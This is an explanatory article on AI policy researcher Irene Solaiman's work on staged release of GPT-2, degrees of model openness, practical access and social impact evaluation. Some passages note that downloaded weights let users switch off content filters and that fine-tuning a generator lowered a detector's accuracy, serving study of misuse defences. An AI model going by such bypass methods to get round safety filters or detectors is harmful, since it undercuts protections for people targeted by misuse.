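# Irene Solaiman's X account on staged release and open-model policy

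## The account, its author and the staged release of GPT-2

Irene Solaiman is an American AI policy researcher who posts on X as @IreneSolaiman. She is Chief Policy Officer at Hugging Face, which runs the main platform for sharing open AI models. Before that she worked at OpenAI, where in 2019 she helped plan the staged release of the language model GPT-2. Much of her published work since then concerns who should get access to AI models, and on what terms.

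Irene Solaiman's Hugging Face profile page shows the handle IreneSolaiman next to a list of papers and policy articles. A search found no readable posts from the X account, either on X or quoted elsewhere, so its tone, frequency and readership can't be judged. Her papers, talks and interviews are the record of her ideas.

Solaiman studied international relations at the University of Maryland and took a master's in public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School. She was also a student fellow in the ethics and governance of AI at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, according to *Irene Solaiman*, a biography from her OpenAI years on the OECD's AI site. At OpenAI she led public policy and started research on bias and social impact, according to FWD50's *Irene Solaiman*, a speaker biography. She then spent almost a year on AI policy at the property company Zillow, and joined Hugging Face in April 2022.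 Her title there was head of global policy in SCAI's *Irene Solaiman* (2023), a conference biography, and in her talk about two years later, *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*. She became Chief Policy Officer in 2025, but many pages still give her old title. By mid-September 2026 the chip maker Nvidia had made a large offer for Hugging Face. Mallaby and Patterson discussed the offer as a contest between visions of AI in *Nvidia’s Hugging Face Deal Highlights the Dangers of Open-Weight Models*.

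### Weights, and why release is hard to undo

A trained model consists largely of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are adjusted during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and modify it. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) defines open-weight models as those whose developers release the weights publicly. The developer of a fully open system also releases the training data, code and documentation. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers usually use the model through a programming interface, or API. Other arrangements fall in between, and Solaiman later sorted them into a gradient of six levels.

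A developer can change an API or switch it off, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. In July 2026, 32 technology companies and industry organisations, including Hugging Face and OpenAI, signed a statement against premature restrictions on open-weight models. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), the signatories nevertheless acknowledged that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Staged release is a response to this problem, because a developer that waits can still publish later.

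### Four models in nine months

GPT-2 is a language model that continues a given text word by word. OpenAI trained it in four sizes and announced the work in February 2019, but published only the smallest version. In the announcement, OpenAI listed the malicious uses it could imagine, which were misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, automated production of abusive or faked social media posts, and automated spam and phishing. Larger versions tended to write more coherent text, so OpenAI expected them to be better at these tasks.

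*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) is the main account of what followed. OpenAI published the report in August and updated it in November.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters in the released model | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Announcement and research paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes; a simple detector |
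| August | 774 million | First version of the report; a legal agreement for sharing models between organisations |
| November | 1,558 million (usually rounded to 1.5 billion) | Updated report; a stronger detector |

The 2023 Innovators Under 35 award profile *Irene Solaiman* credits her with leading this approach and recommending release in phases. The report has more than a dozen authors, so some of the credit belongs to others.

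Solaiman later defined staged release, in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), as release over a predetermined period. GPT-2's schedule was less fixed. When OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version in August 2019, it planned to publish the largest version "in a few months", but said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the new model could change the plan.

The argument for staged release has three premises. What people learn from a smaller model must apply to the larger one the developer is still withholding. Someone must use the months between releases for research and safeguards. Nobody else must publish an equivalent model first, because further delay would then protect no one.

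### What smaller models revealed about larger ones

OpenAI's worry about fake news depended on whether readers would believe the text. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University, one of OpenAI's research partners, asked people to judge the credibility of GPT-2's articles and of real ones from the New York Times. OpenAI reported in August that in one group 72% found the generated articles credible, compared with 83% for the real ones. Because a person had generated the samples and chosen which to show, as a disinformation operation would, the 72% fairly represents the threat but not the model working alone.

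Solaiman and colleagues report a follow-up survey comparing the credibility of text from three sizes of GPT-2 on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter model averaged 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the largest model 6.91. The parameter count roughly doubled at each step, but the score rose by 0.65 the first time and by 0.19 the second. Studying the 774-million version would therefore have given researchers a good idea of how convincing the full model was, while those who had studied only the versions public before August would have underestimated it.

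Text from the larger models was harder to detect. The simple detector counted single words and pairs of words. When GPT-2 drew from its full range of predictions, the detector was right 88% of the time on text from the smallest model and 74% on text from the largest. When GPT-2 could choose only among the 40 likeliest words, accuracy fell from 97% on the smallest model to 93% on the largest. A platform that had tested its defences only on the smallest model, released in February, would have overestimated how well they worked on the largest, released in November.

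Solaiman and colleagues also built a stronger detector by retraining another language model, RoBERTa, to tell GPT-2's text from human writing. It caught about 95% of the largest model's output. They found that text from larger models was harder to classify, and that training on such text made detectors more robust. People building detectors therefore needed the largest model's output early, and they could get it from the May dataset six months before the weights came out.

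Even a detector that is 95% accurate needs other checks. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 posts on a platform are machine-written and that the detector errs on 5% of both kinds. It correctly flags 95 machine-written posts but also flags 495 posts by people, so about five in six of its flags are wrong. OpenAI estimated that a deployed system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy, and wanted any statistical test to be combined with human judgement and information about a text's origin. In an experiment with GLTR, a tool that highlights statistically predictable words, untrained readers recognised generated text 54% of the time without the tool and 72% with it.

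The premise holds for credibility between the two largest sizes but fails for simple detection across the full range. It also mattered less in practice than the argument for staging suggests, because much of the evidence about the full-size model came from studying it directly. OpenAI gave its partners gated access to that model before releasing it, meaning that only users approved by the developer could use it.

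### How OpenAI used the intervals

Cornell was one of four outside institutions that took part. A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute examined how extremists could misuse GPT-2, the University of Oregon developed probes for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether detectors still worked after the model was fine-tuned, or trained further on specialised text. OpenAI also testified in Congress about synthetic media and began work on publication norms with the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and nonprofits.

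The Middlebury researchers showed that the misuse was possible by fine-tuning GPT-2 on writing from four ideologies (white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist) and generating synthetic propaganda for each. OpenAI monitored the kinds of online communities that coordinate disinformation and abuse to find out whether anyone was attempting it. Solaiman and colleagues divide potential attackers into people with little skill and few resources, people with moderate programming ability who might build a spam tool, and well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as state-sponsored groups.

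The researchers found people discussing misuse, but no direct misuse of GPT-2 in public forums. The discussion had died down by the May release. The participants showed little understanding of machine learning, and the researchers attributed their interest to press coverage of the February announcement. If that is right, publicity about a model OpenAI had called risky drew some of the attention the company then had to monitor.

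It is unclear how reassuring this is. Solaiman and colleagues concede that state-level groups are much harder to observe, and they knew of several governments experimenting with GPT-2 and similar models. The method also has a built-in weakness, because if attackers ignore a small model whose text is poor, that is little evidence of what they would do with a better one. The inference from the 774-million-parameter model to the largest is safer, since their credibility scores were close, but it rested on only about three months of observation. Solaiman later wrote in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that substantial research on social effects takes weeks or months and sometimes years.

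The best-argued objection of 2019 in the report came from a team at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, which had built GROVER, a model similar to GPT-2 that writes news articles. GROVER could also detect generated text, and its largest version recognised text from GROVER models with 92% accuracy. Larger versions were better detectors. The team concluded that developers should release large generators because defenders need them, and on this view a delay leaves defenders without their best tool.

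Solaiman and colleagues agreed that release has such benefits, but replied that it also enables the misuse, and that attackers can get past the defences. In one experiment, they used the original GPT-2 to detect generated text by the probability it assigned to that text, which worked 83% to 85% of the time. Accuracy fell to 76% after they fine-tuned the generator on Amazon reviews. An attacker with the weights can thus make a fixed detector less accurate. But the result also supports the GROVER team's case, because defenders need the weights to create and study fine-tuned variants. Published samples are enough to train an ordinary detector, and OpenAI relied on its partners for work that required the weights.

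Under that arrangement, OpenAI chose who could examine its model. Researchers from Cornell and Middlebury also co-wrote the report. Such co-authorship is normal in collaborative research but falls short of an outside audit. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford study of large general-purpose models, interprets the GPT-2 release as an attempt to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. It recommends that audits take place during a staged release and that a neutral board decide who gets early access. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results.

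OpenAI could also have made a firmer commitment. Its August post named the kinds of evidence that could delay the last model but set no level of misuse, credibility or detector accuracy that would do so. Without such a threshold, it is hard to tell whether OpenAI based the schedule on the findings.

### The replications

By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Others could clearly build an equivalent, so the third premise depended on their restraint.

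Several others then held back models of their own. The GROVER team withheld its larger models at first. Hugging Face, three years before Solaiman joined it, released a conversational demo based on GPT-2 but kept its larger model private. The Israeli company AI21 Labs published only a version of its text generator that matched the public GPT-2 and GROVER models in size. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish a replication of GPT-2 but changed his mind after talking with researchers. OpenAI concluded that coordination is "difficult, but possible". It said that conversations between organisations touch on proprietary systems and that it is often unclear whom to approach.

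In its August post, OpenAI wrote that nobody had publicly released a model as large as the full GPT-2. Later that month, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two students at Brown University, published their own model with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI's policy had therefore delayed public access to a model of that size by about six months. OpenAI released its largest model in November. Until then, it could keep studying the model and improving its detector, but withholding the model no longer kept a generator of that size from the public.

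Later cases have cast more doubt on the premise. In 2022, Stability AI began a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion, with a hosted version first and the weights to come later. Solaiman recounts in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that the weights leaked after 12 days, and she uses the case to argue for protection against leaks during staging. In its *2024 NTIA Response*, a filing to a US government agency, Hugging Face claimed that a comparable open model had followed every recent prominent closed one.

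In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, as Hedlin reports. If that gap holds and a developer spreads the release of a frontier model over nine months, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, others would publish the weights of models with comparable cyber capabilities before the release was complete.

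## Degrees of openness: the six-level gradient and practical access

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman replaced the terms "open" and "closed" with a scale of six levels, based on generative AI systems that developers had announced between 2018 and 2022. Neither term describes the early release of GPT-2 well. For nine months in 2019, anyone could read about its largest version, but only OpenAI and its partners could use it.

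| Level | Example | What outsiders can do | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fully closed | Gopher, a DeepMind language model | Read what the developer chooses to publish | Everything, including whether anyone knows the system exists |
| 2. Gradual or staged | GPT-2 in 2019 | Use whatever is out so far | The timing and content of later steps |
| 3. Hosted | Midjourney, an image generator | Enter prompts and see the outputs | Weights, filters and user accounts |
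| 4. Cloud-based or API | GPT-3 | Send queries from their own software and, on some services, fine-tune the model | Weights, usage limits, activity logs and accounts |
| 5. Downloadable | OPT-175B, a Meta language model | Run, study and modify the model on their own hardware | Unreleased components, and licence terms that are hard to enforce |
| 6. Fully open | BLOOM, a language model from the BigScience research community | Also inspect the training data and code | Little beyond the licence terms |

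Outsiders learn more at each step towards the open end, and the developer loses some control. The developer of a fully closed system can show only flattering samples, such as generated pictures of animals but none of people, so nobody else can check the system for bias. An API lets outsiders test more systematically. People used a testing tool built by EleutherAI, a research collective, to work out the undisclosed sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Once people can download a model, they can also switch off its content filters.

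Solaiman treats gating as a separate choice, which a developer can make at the hosted, API or downloadable level but not for a fully open system, which by definition has no gate. Gating works best when the model stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can revoke access. It is unreliable for downloads, since an approved researcher can pass the weights to a colleague. Solaiman still considers it a useful barrier, but points out that it lets the developer decide who gets access.

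### What a developer can release besides the model

The levels mostly describe access to the model itself, meaning its weights and the ability to query, adapt or study it. Solaiman divides the other components into two groups. Those for risk analysis include the training data, evaluation results, documentation of the model's abilities and risks, and information about the workers who helped to tune it. Those for replication include the technical paper, the training code and settings, and the records from training runs. Developers tend to withhold risk-analysis material because of concerns about intellectual property, consent or privacy, and replication material because of concerns about competition, intellectual property or misuse.

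The groups overlap. Nobody can rebuild the same model without the original training data, even with all the code and settings, and a researcher looking for sources of bias may want the code as well as the data.

How much openness a researcher needs depends on the question. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) compares closed models, which it matches to Solaiman's hosted level, with open-weight models, which it matches to the downloadable level. A closed model is enough to prove that a behaviour is possible, because that takes only one example. Measuring how well a closed model performs is harder, since the provider may change it between tests. When OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the spring of 2023, results on a test of recognising prime numbers shifted by as much as 60%. The researcher also can't tell whether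 an answer came from the language model or from the hidden instructions, filters and tools around it.

Downloadable weights solve both problems for anyone with the hardware to run the model. Research on a model's internal workings requires the weights, which hosted access doesn't provide, and sometimes the training data or code too.

### Release trends from 2018 to 2022

Solaiman found that restricted releases of language models became more common after GPT-2. Models with fewer than six billion parameters were generally more open, while more powerful ones tended to be closed, especially those from large companies. Across text, images, audio and video, the number of new systems rose sharply after 2021, and so did the number of closed ones. Google and DeepMind had the most closed systems. OpenAI most often chose a level of access in between, and the most open systems came from smaller organisations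 founded on openness.

Her sample is not exhaustive and leaves out fine-tuned versions. It also can't show why developers closed their larger models. Caution about misuse could explain this, but so could commercial interest, because the companies that could afford the largest models also had the most to sell.

The tendency for larger models to be more closed did not last. Meta later released the weights of a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. In a talk published in May 2025 by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, Solaiman said that in 2023 she had not thought through how widely other people would build open-weight models into their own systems. She gave DeepSeek's smaller models as an example.

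### Three hard cases

Solaiman classifies each system by its original release. GPT-2 therefore counts as staged because of OpenAI's decision in 2019, although she notes that it might count as downloadable today. Anyone can now download the model, so a regulator worried about present misuse needs to know its current level of openness.

Stable Diffusion's weights leaked 12 days into hosted access, so people could download the model regardless of Stability AI's schedule. Solaiman still lists it as an attempt at staged release. A level on her scale can therefore reflect what a developer intended, while the developer's actual control also depends on how well it protects the weights.

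Recent releases by the AI company Anthropic are harder to place on the scale. They came three years after the 2023 paper, so the classification here applies Solaiman's definitions but is not hers. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to partners that maintain important software infrastructure, and allowed them to use it only for cybersecurity, mainly because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the model's abilities and safety tests in more than 240 pages. Access was gated and near the closed end of the scale, but much of the material for risk analysis was public.

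On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners. Anthropic describes them as two configurations of one model. In Fable 5, separate AI systems check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers those requests instead. Anthropic reported that this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Mythos 5 runs with some of these safeguards lifted. Both versions are at the API level of the gradient, although only Mythos 5, which is limited to vetted partners, performs hacking tasks.

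Between April and June, Anthropic held back a dangerous ability, spent two months on safeguards and then gave the public a version with that ability blocked. This resembles a staged release, but Fable 5 was a new model and Anthropic never published any weights. Solaiman's definition also calls for a predetermined period, whereas Anthropic made release conditional on the safeguards being strong enough. "Gated API access, followed by public API access with safeguards" is clumsier than any of the six labels but more accurate. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only vetted organisations can still use the current version with fewer safeguards.

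A developer keeps control over access at this level, as the events that followed show. On 12 June the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. It could not have complied if the weights had been downloadable. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

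### Whether one line can order every release

In the Wisconsin Law Review, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) call the division into open and closed a dangerous oversimplification that the AI debate inherited from open-source software. Six levels are better than two, but releases can still be hard to rank when they make different components public. If one developer publishes a model's weights but nothing about its training data, and another publishes the data and evaluation results but keeps the weights private, it is not obvious which release is more open.

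One release is clearly more open than another if it is at least as open on every component and more open on at least one. If each is more open on a different component, ranking them requires deciding how much each component matters. Solaiman's scale ranks releases largely by access to the model. This suits readers concerned about misuse, since a developer can't recall released weights. It is less helpful to readers who want to know whether a company trained its model on private data. Solaiman acknowledges that the scale does not capture all the components and details of a release.

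Staging also fits awkwardly on the gradient, because it is a schedule and the other levels are kinds of access. Each step in the GPT-2 release put downloadable weights online, whereas Stability AI planned to move from hosted access to downloadable weights. The Institute for Security and Technology's *How Does Access Impact Risk* (2023) offers a revised scale whose second to sixth levels are query API, modular API, gated download, non-gated download and fully open. None of these is a schedule, and gating becomes part of the order, at least for downloads.

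Mozilla's *Technical Readout Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* distinguishes gradients like Solaiman's from binary definitions and from scoring systems, which rate a model on a list of attributes and report a total such as 7 out of 9. A score can cover data, code and documentation as well as weights, but the total doesn't show which points a model lost. A developer that withholds weights and code could score the same 7 as one that withholds training data and evaluation results, though outsiders can run and modify only the second developer's model. A simple total also counts every attribute equally, which few people who care about either misuse or transparency would accept.

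The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Exploring a Gradient Approach to the Openness of AI System Components* draws on Solaiman's work but applies the gradient to individual components. This is probably the best way to describe a release, because nobody has to decide in advance which component matters most. However, a profile of several components doesn't rank releases by openness, and a law that treats open models differently still needs a threshold.

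### From available to accessible

All these definitions describe what a developer has released. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) consider whether people can use it. They call a component available once the developer has released it, and accessible only if people have the means to use it. Hugging Face, whose business includes hosting open models, supported the research and had also funded the 2023 paper. The co-authors include researchers at Stanford and the Center for AI Safety, though according to the paper, authorship doesn't imply agreement with every point.

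The paper divides practical access into three axes. Resourcing covers the hardware, hosting and running costs. Technical usability covers whether people can operate the system, which depends on its interface, the skill it requires, its speed, its licence and any limits on age or region. Utility covers whether the system is useful to a particular person, for instance whether it works in their language or accepts images or long documents.

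Solaiman and colleagues then compared two open-weight and two closed-weight models that ranked at the top of a Stanford leaderboard in early 2025. Developers have since replaced all four with stronger models, and the prices date from the comparison. A token is a word or part of a word.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek v3 | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Open | Open | Closed | Closed |
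| Processors for running it oneself | 12 Nvidia H100s, about $300,000 | 8 Nvidia H200s, about $256,000 | Not possible | Not possible |
| API price per million tokens (input / output) | $5 / $16 | $0.27 / $1.10 | $10 / $30 | $3 / $15 |
| Chat interface | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Languages listed | 8 | About 70 | 27 | 13 |
| Accepts images | No | No | Yes | Yes |

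The hardware cost depends on the size of the model. Llama's weights take up 810 gigabytes at their original precision, and an H100 processor holds 80, so loading them takes 11 processors. Inputs of the maximum length need another 123 gigabytes, which raises the total to 12 processors. Storing the weights at half the precision lowers the minimum to eight processors, which cost about $200,000, not including servers, electricity and maintenance.

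Few people would pay that, and most don't need to, because they can use an API. At the prices in the table, a million tokens in and a million out cost $1.37 with DeepSeek, $18 with Claude, $21 with Llama and $40 with GPT-4. For the $300,000 that the processors alone cost, a Llama user could have bought about 14 billion tokens in and 14 billion out. Open weights were also a poor guide to price, since DeepSeek and Llama both had them, but DeepSeek was by far the cheapest of the four and Llama cost more than Claude.

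Solaiman and colleagues conclude that similar considerations apply to open and closed models. The table supports this for interfaces and fine-tuning, where all four models are alike. The language figures are weaker evidence because they come from the developers' own documentation, and a model may still work badly in a listed language.

A teacher who can't program but wants help with a lesson plan can open ChatGPT in a web browser and type a question, perhaps without paying, even though its weights are closed. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B are free to download, but the teacher can't do anything with them. In the 2025 talk, Solaiman asked the audience how many had used a language model through a text box and how many had hosted one themselves using Python. Far fewer had hosted one, even at an event for people who work on AI.

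The teacher could still use Llama through a chat interface hosted by another company. The barrier is therefore to running the model independently, which brings privacy and stability. Open-weight models reach the general public largely because someone else pays for the hardware. Small models are an exception, and Solaiman and colleagues cite a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters that runs on a phone.

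### Why wider access raises both benefit and risk

An easy-to-use interface that helps a teacher also helps someone with bad intentions and no technical skill. The man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas on 1 January 2025 had used ChatGPT to plan the attack. Solaiman attributes this to ChatGPT's ease of use, not to anything special about the model. The case shows that attackers use accessible tools, but it doesn't show that he would have failed without ChatGPT.

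Each axis affects both beneficial and harmful use. High running costs shut out poorly funded researchers but also discourage people from producing harmful material in bulk. Support for a less widely spoken language lets its speakers use and build AI, but it also lets attackers use the model in that language, and the company may have few staff who can monitor such use. Solaiman and colleagues cite social media companies' monitoring failures as a precedent.

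Wider access doesn't necessarily make a release worse on balance. If new users resemble the existing ones, doubling the number of users roughly doubles both the good and the harm, so a release that was worthwhile before is still worthwhile. The balance changes when the new users are different, for example when a simple interface brings in attackers who could not have run the model themselves. It also changes when the number of users outgrows the provider's ability to supervise them. A service that gets millions of queries a day has to rely on automatic filters, and making them stricter catches more abuse but also refuses more legitimate requests, which drives users away.

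*Beyond Release* lists benefits and risks for each variable, but it doesn't estimate their size, say how to weigh them, or propose a point at which a developer should hold back. It is most useful as a checklist for finding out who gains access after a change such as a price cut or a new interface.

Its finding that open and closed models raise similar considerations also holds better for access than for control. Three days after the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the model as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and the company could still withdraw it from all of them. A platform like Hugging Face can at most stop new downloads of an open-weight model from its own site.

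## Evaluating the social impacts of generative AI

Social impact evaluation measures how an AI system affects people and society, for example through bias, unequal performance, loss of privacy or carbon emissions. A capability test measures what a model can do, and might find that it solves 90% of a set of maths problems in English. A social impact evaluation would measure the gap if the model solved only 60% of the same problems in Bengali. *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) concentrates on harmful effects that evaluators can already measure.

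Tests for catastrophic misuse, such as government tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, cover extreme, intentional harm. Most social impacts involve no attacker and come from building the system or from ordinary use. The two categories overlap, since the 2023 framework also covers surveillance and weaponisation.

Evaluation is also different from mitigation, which tries to reduce a harm once someone has found it. Solaiman's early work at OpenAI did both.

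### Changing GPT-3's behaviour with 80 examples

Solaiman, who is of Bangladeshi descent, tested OpenAI's GPT models in Bengali and studied their biases in English. The published record doesn't establish that she was the first person to test large language models for social bias, as some biographical accounts claim. The University of Oregon was developing bias probes for GPT-2 in 2019, and Solaiman's 2021 paper cites earlier analyses that found negative associations with race, gender and religion in GPT-3's text. She may have run unpublished tests before any of these. The FWD50 biography makes the safer claim that she started this research at OpenAI.

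*Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (Solaiman and Dennison, 2021) describes an experiment on GPT-3, which OpenAI has long since replaced, so its results are now historical. Solaiman and Dennison chose eight sensitive subjects, including health, violence and political opinion, and wrote down how the model should treat each one. On human characteristics, for example, it should treat beauty as subjective and oppose unhealthy standards. They wrote 80 questions, and a professional writer answered each in 40 to 340 words. Only ten questions, such as "What makes a person beautiful?", targeted subjects on which GPT-3 had done badly, while the other 70 covered general topics like housing policy and statistics. Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned GPT-3 on the answers, tested it, and repeated the process once to fix weak spots.

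The dataset was about 120 kilobytes, according to OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021). GPT-3's original training data was nearly five million times larger.

Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia to check whether fine-tuning on any well-written text would improve the answers. Each model answered 40 test questions three times. Three people then rated every answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the intended position, without knowing which model had written it. The Perspective API, an automatic tool, estimated how likely readers were to find the answers toxic. Solaiman and Dennison also counted the words that each model most often associated with particular genders, religions and races.

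The models fine-tuned on the 80 answers got significantly better ratings and lower toxicity scores, and the effect was strongest in the largest model, with 175 billion parameters. The control models' toxicity was between that of these models and that of the originals, so the quality of the writing explained only part of the improvement. Of the 40 test questions, 34 had no close equivalent in the training set, which suggests that the model had generalised. The model lost little ability, with its accuracy staying within 1% of the original's on 12 of 18 standard tests and within 3% on the rest.

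The word associations were more mixed. In the largest model, the top word for "White" changed from "Supremacy" to "Canadians", and for "Muslim" from "Brotherhood" to "Heterosexual". Some smaller fine-tuned models still associated Muslims with terrorism.

The human ratings measured agreement with positions that Solaiman and Dennison had written themselves, largely from US and international human rights law. They show that a developer can steer a model toward chosen positions with few examples, but not that those positions are right. Solaiman and Dennison acknowledge that the method could in theory support nearly any position. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) welcomes the human involvement but objects that it requires labour, time and money, and that the outcome depends on the values of the engineers, writers and raters.

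Solaiman and Dennison had partly anticipated this. They considered their method cheap compared with retraining a model, and they wanted community representatives and social scientists to help choose the values. They also acknowledged that their positions came from a US perspective, that making a dataset for every affected culture would be difficult, and that setting positions for a large group could marginalise minorities within it. OpenAI's post left open who should be consulted.

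### Seven categories for the system, five for society

The 2023 framework is broader than PALMS and covers images, audio and video as well as text. Solaiman and Zeerak Talat are its first two authors and contributed equally. Thirty experts from industry, academia, civil society and government worked out the categories in two workshops, and researchers spent a year reviewing the existing tests for each one.

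Seven categories apply to the base system, meaning a model and components such as its training data, before anyone has chosen an application for it:

- bias, including stereotypes and demeaning portrayals of a group
- sensitive content, such as hate speech, and the cultural values that a model reflects
- disparate performance across groups of people
- environmental costs, such as energy use and carbon emissions
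- privacy, including leaks of personal information from the training data
- the financial costs of building and running the system
- labour, meaning the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content

The other five concern people and society. One is trustworthiness and autonomy, which includes trust in the media and overreliance on a system's answers. Another is inequality, marginalisation and violence, which includes the erasure of communities. The remaining three are concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and ecosystem and environment.

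Solaiman and colleagues separate impacts in the base system from impacts in society because a developer can examine a base system without knowing how people will use it, whereas effects on society depend on where and how someone deploys it. Before release, an evaluator can count how often a model describes a doctor as a man when the prompt doesn't specify a gender. Whether this bias keeps a woman from getting a job depends on whether a hospital uses the model in hiring and on who checks its recommendations. The framework still links every base-system category to at least one category in society.

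Harm depends so much on context that testing a model without any gives only narrow insights. Solaiman and colleagues accept this, but argue that such tests can find patterns that are unacceptable in any context. Bad results are therefore more informative than good ones. A model that produces racial slurs in response to harmless questions is unsuitable almost everywhere, but one that passes the same test may still do harm in a setting nobody tried. They also say that no evaluation can justify an application that violates people's rights.

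Three of the seven base-system categories have little to do with the model's answers. Outsiders need records from the developer to find out a model's carbon emissions, its training costs or the pay of the people who labelled its data. These records are much like the components for risk analysis that Solaiman had listed in her work on release.

### Measuring unequal performance across languages

Disparate performance means that a system works less well for some groups than others, leading to unequal outcomes. It differs from stereotyping, because a model can describe Bengali speakers respectfully and still answer them badly. One cause is a shortage of training data, since some languages have less digitised text and fewer speakers online. The gap can widen if developers train new models on text generated by older ones.

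BehanBox's *The Biases And Blinkers Of Big Tech's Language Models*, an article based on interviews in Bangladesh, India and Bhutan, describes chatbots that are eloquent in English but give garbled answers in Urdu or Bengali. Newer models may do better, which is a reason to keep measuring the gap.

The basic method is to give the model equivalent tasks in each language, mark them by the same criteria and report the results separately. If a model gets 90% right in English and 60% in Bengali, and nine in ten users write in English and the rest in Bengali, its average for all users is 87%. The gap between the languages is clear from the worst-group score, which is 60%, and from the ratio of the lowest score to the highest, which is 0.67, but not from the average.

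Small groups are harder to measure. With only 100 Bengali questions, the margin of error on the 60% would be about ten percentage points either way. Combining 20 languages, two genders and five age groups gives 200 groups, and few tests have enough data for each.

Even a precise score depends on what the evaluator counts as good performance. If the Bengali questions are translated from an American test, the score may show whether the model can discuss American subjects in Bengali, but not whether it can help someone in Dhaka with a local problem. Solaiman and colleagues argue that there is no "view from nowhere" and that any measurement imposes a particular frame of reference. They point to evaluations that people from the relevant culture help design. They also warn against treating a country as a single culture, because the test may reflect only the views of the country's dominant group.

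OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* describes a test of this kind. Experts in India with native-level command of the relevant languages wrote questions about their own regions and specialties, and set weighted criteria for grading the answers. Another model checks each answer against those criteria. This addresses the translation problem but makes languages harder to compare, because a lower score in one may only mean its experts wrote harder questions. OpenAI also tried the questions on its own strongest models and kept the difficult ones, so the scores don't represent everyday use.

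Accuracy also doesn't measure price. The same content can take more tokens in a language that is rare in the training data. Because providers usually charge by the token, a Bengali speaker could pay more than an English speaker for an equally good answer.

### Which impacts developers and outsiders evaluate

The EvalEval Coalition (short for "evaluating evaluations"), hosted by Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and EleutherAI, treats the 2023 framework as its founding work. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), the coalition's largest study of social impacts, examined 186 reports that developers had published with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them from outsiders. It also included interviews with ten people from organisations that develop models. The study applies Solaiman's framework but is mainly other people's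 work; she was one of six advisers.

The researchers scored each report from 0 to 3 in the seven base-system categories. A vague mention earned 1, a concrete result 2, and a result with enough detail to understand the method 3. For each category, the table shows how many of the developers' release reports did not mention it and how many outside evaluations the researchers recorded, counting each model separately.

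| Category | Release reports with nothing | Outside evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content | 50% | 1,388 |
| Disparate performance | 65% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Data and moderation labour | 92% | 0 |

Developers' reports averaged 0.77 for detail, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. The comparison exaggerates the difference because developers got a zero for every category they left out, while the researchers found outside studies by searching for evaluations of each category. Still, the table shows how much developers omitted. Outsiders have done most to fill the gaps where they can test a model's answers, but they have published nothing on labour, where they depend on developers to disclose information.

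Reporting on open-weight models was more detailed about financial costs, but in the other six categories the effect of open weights was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Some of the coalition's members had worked on models in the study, but the coalition apparently did not favor its host, Hugging Face, whose models averaged 0.43, below the industry average of 0.56.

Reporting has also declined, though not steadily. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely in its most recent release. Across all developers, the average score for reporting on environmental impact fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later, although the first figure covers only four models. The score for bias reporting recovered from 0.32 to 1.09 in the last quarter of the study.

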